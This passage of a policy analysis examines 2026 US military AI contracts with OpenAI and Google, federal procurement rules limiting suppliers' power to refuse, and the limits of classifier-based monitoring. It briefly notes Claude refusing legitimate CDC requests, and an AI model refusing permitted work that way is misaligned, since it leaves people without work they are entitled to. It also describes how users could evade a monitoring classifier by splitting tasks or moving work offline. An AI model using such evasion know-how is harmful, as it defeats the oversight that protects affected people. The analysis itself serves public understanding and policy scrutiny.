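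The Pentagon's account of the document changed several times. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate document indicates that both sides agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February.

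In its reply, OpenAI confirmed that the Department asked for the clause. It is uncertain whether OpenAI ever accepted it, although both parties deny that it did. The signed February amendment has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted the section's entire text.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that the model should answer lawful military requests that a consumer model would refuse. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and an army planning lawful strikes would want a model that answers. A low refusal rate is also compatible with strict red lines if forbidden requests are rare. If 500 of a million requests crossed a red line and the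 model refused exactly those 500, its refusal rate would be only 0.05%. But promising a low rate gives a developer a reason to avoid refusals in doubtful cases, where the red lines matter most.

### Google's reported terms

Google has not published any of its contract for classified work. The Information reported the terms on 28 April 2026, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the report relied on a single anonymous source. A source, possibly the same person, also confirmed the "all lawful use" language to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

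Under the reported wording, the Pentagon "should not" use Google's AI to watch people in the United States on a mass scale or to run autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Experts told Fortune that this puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The wording is also ambiguous. The phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable as long as an official supervised it.

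Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. For example, if a filter blocked every request that scored above 0.5 for risk, the Pentagon could ask Google to raise the threshold to 0.9. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might weaken its assurances.

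A duty to adjust filters has a legitimate purpose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed this kind of help when Claude refused its staff's requests. A narrower clause could have required Google to correct mistaken refusals while letting it keep the filters that enforce its stated limits, but the reported terms do not seem to make that distinction.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
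| Evidence for the terms | Clauses published by OpenAI and redacted contract papers | Anonymous sources |
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | Forbidden if "intentional" or "deliberate" | "Should not" happen on a mass scale |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden where existing rules require human control | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight |
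| Control of the safeguards | OpenAI, which claims "full discretion" | Google, but it must adjust them on request |

xAI also accepted "all lawful use", and The Next Web described its deal as having no apparent restrictions. On 1 May the Department announced agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, according to DW. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies had not yet signed formal contracts.

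### Objections from Google's staff

In an open letter published the day before The Information's report, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They warned that secrecy could hide harmful uses from the people who build the models. The letter later gathered about a thousand signatures, according to a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Another DeepMind researcher, Alex Turner, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and that it contained "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June.

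Similar protests had worked in 2018, when Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over that project, told Fortune that employees now have less influence. Layoffs have made them easier to replace, and Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. In February 2025 the company dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. This time it told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

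These objections matter for enforcement as well as for company politics. Microsoft discovered Unit 8200's surveillance only after Microsoft employees and Israeli intelligence officers had spoken to journalists. Google's staff can object to a contract they have heard about, but most will never learn what the military does with the company's Gemini model on a classified network.

### What a classifier could recognise

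In a memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Decoder summarised, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He wrote it within hours of the deal's announcement, before OpenAI published the March wording, and apologised after the memo leaked. Anthropic competed with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so neither company is a neutral judge of the safeguards.

OpenAI's arrangement is clearly stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, if it works as described. A classifier running beside the model receives the text of each request and answer, even on a classified network, and could block an answer, which the monitor in the military version of Claude could not do.

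The public does not know who sees the results of OpenAI's classifiers. Cleared staff may be able to read flagged prompts, or they may receive only totals. The Department may also have to approve each new classifier, as it approved each new version of Claude. If so, OpenAI could not respond quickly to a new way of evading them.

Reviewing the flags would take a lot of work. If the military sent a million requests a day and the classifier flagged 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its weapons classifier, there would be 500 flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 42 hours, or the work of five people. Surveillance is harder to recognise from text, so a classifier for it would probably flag more. If it flagged 5%, reviewing the 50,000 daily flags would take more than 500 people with security clearances.

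Even a large review team could miss surveillance that an analyst had split into small tasks, such as 10,000 separate requests to summarize where a phone, identified only by a number, had been. Comparing stored requests might reveal the pattern, but OpenAI would also have to know that the phones belonged to Americans. The analyst could avoid this check by asking the model to write the search software and then running it on the Department's own computers, so that the model never received the records.

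A classifier also cannot determine whether surveillance of Americans is "deliberate", because that depends on the purpose of the whole operation. OpenAI's monitoring could catch careless or obvious violations, such as a request to profile a list of named American journalists. But OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" its red line on surveillance is too strong, because a lack of alerts would not show that the Department had complied.

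### Cloud hosting and autonomous weapons

OpenAI argues that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. This is partly right. A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour would travel 100 metres if it had to wait two seconds for a distant model to answer, and it would lose the model whenever an enemy jammed its connection. The anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that today's large language models are in any case too slow and too big to run inside something like a drone.

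But a delay of several seconds, or even several minutes, would make no difference when choosing a target. A model in a data centre could read intelligence reports, pick a building and write its coordinates in a file. Another program could send the file to a drone, which would use its own software to fly there and attack. OpenAI's model would have made the most important decision even though no part of it was aboard the weapon.

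This would break the contract only if the model had directed the weapon "independently". If an officer approved each target, the Department could say that a human had made the decision, however little time the officer took. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a "five-second rule", because a person with less time than that may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. OpenAI's classifier would receive the model's suggestion but not the time the officer spent on it, unless the Department sent that information to the system.

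### Blocking, termination and the record so far

OpenAI's contract may also limit what its safety stack can refuse. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* says people on both sides of the Pentagon negotiations believed that an "all legal use" clause would make it unlawful to design a safety stack to refuse legal and otherwise safe requests. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, which would answer this concern, but it has not published the clause that grants this discretion. If the two provisions conflict, the Department could argue that OpenAI must let every lawful request through.

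OpenAI says publicly that it can update the classifiers around its models, a power similar to the one Michael feared Anthropic had over Claude. The Department accepted this arrangement, so the power to change a system after delivery cannot have been its only objection to Anthropic. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, OpenAI cannot rule out that the Department will one day treat a blocked request as a security risk.

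Terminating the contract would be a drastic and, in many cases, weak response. OpenAI would need evidence of a breach, and termination would also stop all the lawful work done with its models. The Department could move that work to Google, xAI or another supplier, some of which have accepted looser terms. Termination would still disrupt the Department, since replacing Claude took months, but it has more alternatives now than in February.

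Relations have grown closer since then. On 31 August the Department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT is there for unclassified work, and the Pentagon approved it after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Contract data from HigherGov show that the Pentagon extended OpenAI's original agreement by a year, to June 2027.

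As of early December 2026, the March wording appears to be the only publicly known use of OpenAI's or Google's powers under these agreements. There is no known case of a blocked military request, an alleged breach or a threat to terminate. The Department may have kept to the limits, or the safeguards may have missed violations. OpenAI may also have blocked requests without the public learning of it, because the details would probably be classified.

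## US procurement rules that limit a supplier's power to refuse

The Department of War negotiated with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google one at a time, but in 2026 the government also wrote rules for all AI suppliers. The department issued a memorandum in January, and the president issued another in June. In October the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, put a contract clause on AI into effect.

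### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" memorandum

The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) requires the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth signed the memorandum on 9 January, seven weeks before he broke with Anthropic. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any contract through which the Department buys AI services, with no exception for particular suppliers or kinds of work.

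The memorandum binds officials, so a company takes on the obligation only when it signs a contract. The memorandum also doesn't settle how much control the company must give up. An "any lawful use" term stops a supplier from treating a lawful use as a breach of contract, but a model "free from" policy limits would also have to answer lawful requests. A company could accept the term and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful tasks, and the two sides could then dispute whether it had met the contract.

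Another passage weakens a supplier's power to withhold new versions. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this "a primary procurement criterion". A supplier that released a model publicly but withheld it from the Department over a suspected forbidden use would fail that criterion after 30 days. Rivals that had delivered on time would then have an advantage in the next competition.

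### The president's memorandum on national security AI

On 5 June President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires officials to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

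It is unclear whether the words about approval apply to the whole list or only to modifying a system. If they apply to the whole list, a supplier can run a classifier that blocks answers as long as the government has approved it. If they apply only to modifications, a supplier is barred from having any ability to prevent use, and even an approved classifier could be prohibited. The first reading is more plausible because the Department had already accepted OpenAI's safety stack. Under either reading, a supplier is not allowed to keep a kill switch secret from the government.

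The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can terminate for default, if the supplier broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no breach. An agency that needs such a company can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

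Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this provision as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That goes somewhat further than the text, which requires a pattern of conduct and never mentions use policies. But the text doesn't define "pattern", and a supplier cannot enforce the memorandum in court.

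The same memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This adds little to existing law, since it doesn't cover legal surveillance, such as the use of location records bought from data brokers. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

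### The GSA clause from March to October

The General Services Administration (GSA) published the first draft of a contract clause on AI systems on 6 March, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse" to produce answers or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including the supplier's use policy.

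The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that the ban on refusals would affect filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is answering. A supplier could therefore have kept the refusals it had trained into a model but might have had to remove its classifiers. This result is odd because classifiers are easier to adjust than trained refusals when they block legitimate work, and they cover some of the most dangerous subjects. A classifier for biological weapons would also have been a discretionary policy if no law required the supplier to screen for them.

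Small resellers would have been responsible for models they did not control. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every provision, even though it had accepted the provider's standard terms online and could not negotiate them.

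The draft also required "eyes off" handling of government data, including prompts, answers and logs. A supplier's staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and they had to record each access in a log the government could see. Checking whether an agency was following the supplier's use policy would have been hard to justify on either ground.

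Only the government had an express right to suspend use, which it could do until the supplier had fixed any performance problems. The supplier could not revoke the licence it had granted. But an agency and a supplier could agree, for a particular order, to change the paragraph containing the licence and the ban on refusals, so an agency that wanted stronger safeguards could have kept them.

The draft drew immediate criticism from industry, and GSA published a revised version on 17 June. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the licence remained irrevocable but was now "strictly limited" to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. It covered only the model's commercially available features and functions, unless the contract specified otherwise. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*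 (2026) adds that suppliers gained protection for their trade secrets and a chance to correct problems before termination. Neither firm mentions whether the ban on refusals was kept, changed or removed.

Under the June change to the licence, an agency that buys a chatbot to summarise benefit claims could not use it to track protesters, even if the tracking was lawful. However, the limit would come from the agency's own description of the work, which could be broad.

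In its August comments, the Professional Services Council, a contractors' group, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted a clearer scope and lighter duties for developers of open-weight models (PSC (2026)). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Civil liberties groups objected mainly to the requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles", which they feared officials could use to punish companies for the viewpoints in their models' outputs.

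GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its buying rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers can add it to existing ones. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several changes from the June draft. The final clause drops most references to the unbiased principles and instead requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts to have their models give factual, objective answers. The government can now suspend use "at any time", not just until the supplier fixes a problem. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026), the clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

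Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the shorter version would do much less harm but that an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that the government could still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she found unclear. The clause has been in force for less than two months, so there is little evidence of how agencies apply it.

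### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act raised the more extreme possibility that the government could make a company sell. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of its powers periodically. At the time of the threat, the act let the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. It also let him allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeyed faced a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible could go to prison for up to a year.

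The government could have demanded the existing military version of Claude without the two prohibitions in Anthropic's contract. Anthropic could not enforce those prohibitions technically, so this would have given the Department most of what it wanted without changing the software. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", and Anthropic could have argued that its prohibitions were such terms because they had been in force for years. The government could have replied that the phrase covers matters such as price and delivery, not what a buyer later does with the product.

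An order to retrain Claude so that it refused nothing lawful would have been harder to defend. The government's power to set priorities lets it decide whose order a company fills first, but does not obviously let it redesign the product. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could have cited its 2020 use of the Defense Production Act to order the carmaker General Motors to make ventilators, though General Motors was already preparing to make them. Anthropic could also have argued that forcing its engineers to train different values into a model would violate the First Amendment, but that argument is largely untested.

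Forcing Anthropic to retrain a model also posed a practical problem. The Department feared that the company might secretly tamper with a future model, and it would have had more reason to fear this if Anthropic had retrained one against its will. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk instead of using the act, so no court had to decide what the act allows.

### Limits that Congress could write into law

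An "any lawful use" clause makes legislation more important, because a new prohibition would narrow the permitted uses in every contract that contains the clause. If Congress banned the analysis of Americans' purchased location data, the clause would no longer allow the Department to use any company's model for it, and nobody would have to renegotiate a contract.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not pass it. Such a law would address much of Amodei's objection to legal surveillance without giving any AI company a say in military operations.

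The main limit on autonomous weapons is still a Pentagon directive. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials for some weapons, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The defence secretary can change it, and the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires him only to tell Congress within 30 days. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update by 3 September, and Crowell & Moring warned that it could radically change the American approach. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version, but other suppliers may have no such protection if the new version is looser.

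The dispute with Anthropic prompted new proposals, including Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026. It would prohibit the Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for killing without human authorisation, or for launching nuclear weapons. By late April, Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI. Such limits are most likely to become law through the defence authorisation act, because Congress passes it every year, while separate bills on military technology often fail in committee.

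### Whether a supplier should decide

Officials argue that elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Trump's memorandum describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Company policies are also an unstable protection. Google, for example, dropped its pledge on AI weapons.

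Critics reply that "lawful" often means what the government's own lawyers have approved, sometimes in secret. Legislators who wrote laws before AI also assumed that watching a whole population would take more analysts than any agency could hire. Critics add that a company that declines to sell has not taken control of the military, since the government can buy from another supplier or build its own model.

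The last argument is strong when only one supplier refuses. It would be weaker if all the leading companies refused the same use, because together they could deny the government something that Congress had chosen to permit. The government's rules create the opposite problem, because when every large federal buyer demands the same freedom, a company can keep its limits only by giving up the federal market. It would be better if the government could choose suppliers by their terms without punishing those it rejects, and if Congress set the limits that apply to everyone, which it has done little of so far.

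### Controls a provider can still keep

Trained refusals are the safest control for a supplier under these rules. Even the March draft of the GSA clause did not require retraining, and a refusal stored in the weights gives the supplier no power over a system after delivery. A military buyer can still reject a model that refuses too much and, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, may also be able to label it a supply chain risk.

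A civilian supplier has a reasonable case for keeping classifiers if they are part of its ordinary commercial product and the final licence follows the June wording. Its case would be much weaker if the final licence kept the March ban on refusals. For national security systems, a supplier should get written approval for each classifier and for how it will be updated. The supplier then depends on the customer's consent to block the customer's own requests, and the customer could withdraw that consent.

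The October clause also makes misuse harder to detect from indirect evidence. Its definition of protected information includes records that exist because the government used the model and that support "a material inference" about the government's nonpublic activities, even if no record does so alone. Microsoft's investigation of Unit 8200 relied on inferences of this kind. The clause might stop an AI provider from drawing similar inferences from an agency's billing records.

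Suspension is harder still, because a provider that cuts off a federal customer mid-contract would have to explain how an irrevocable licence allows it. In a national security system, the provider is not supposed to be able to cut off service without approval. It can still decline to renew the contract or bid for the next one, since nothing in the GSA clause or either memorandum requires a provider to sell.

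A supplier that suspects misuse can also raise it with the agency, go public or tell Congress, but the last two have become riskier. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, they must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. An agency accused of misusing a model could therefore help decide what its supplier may show Congress.
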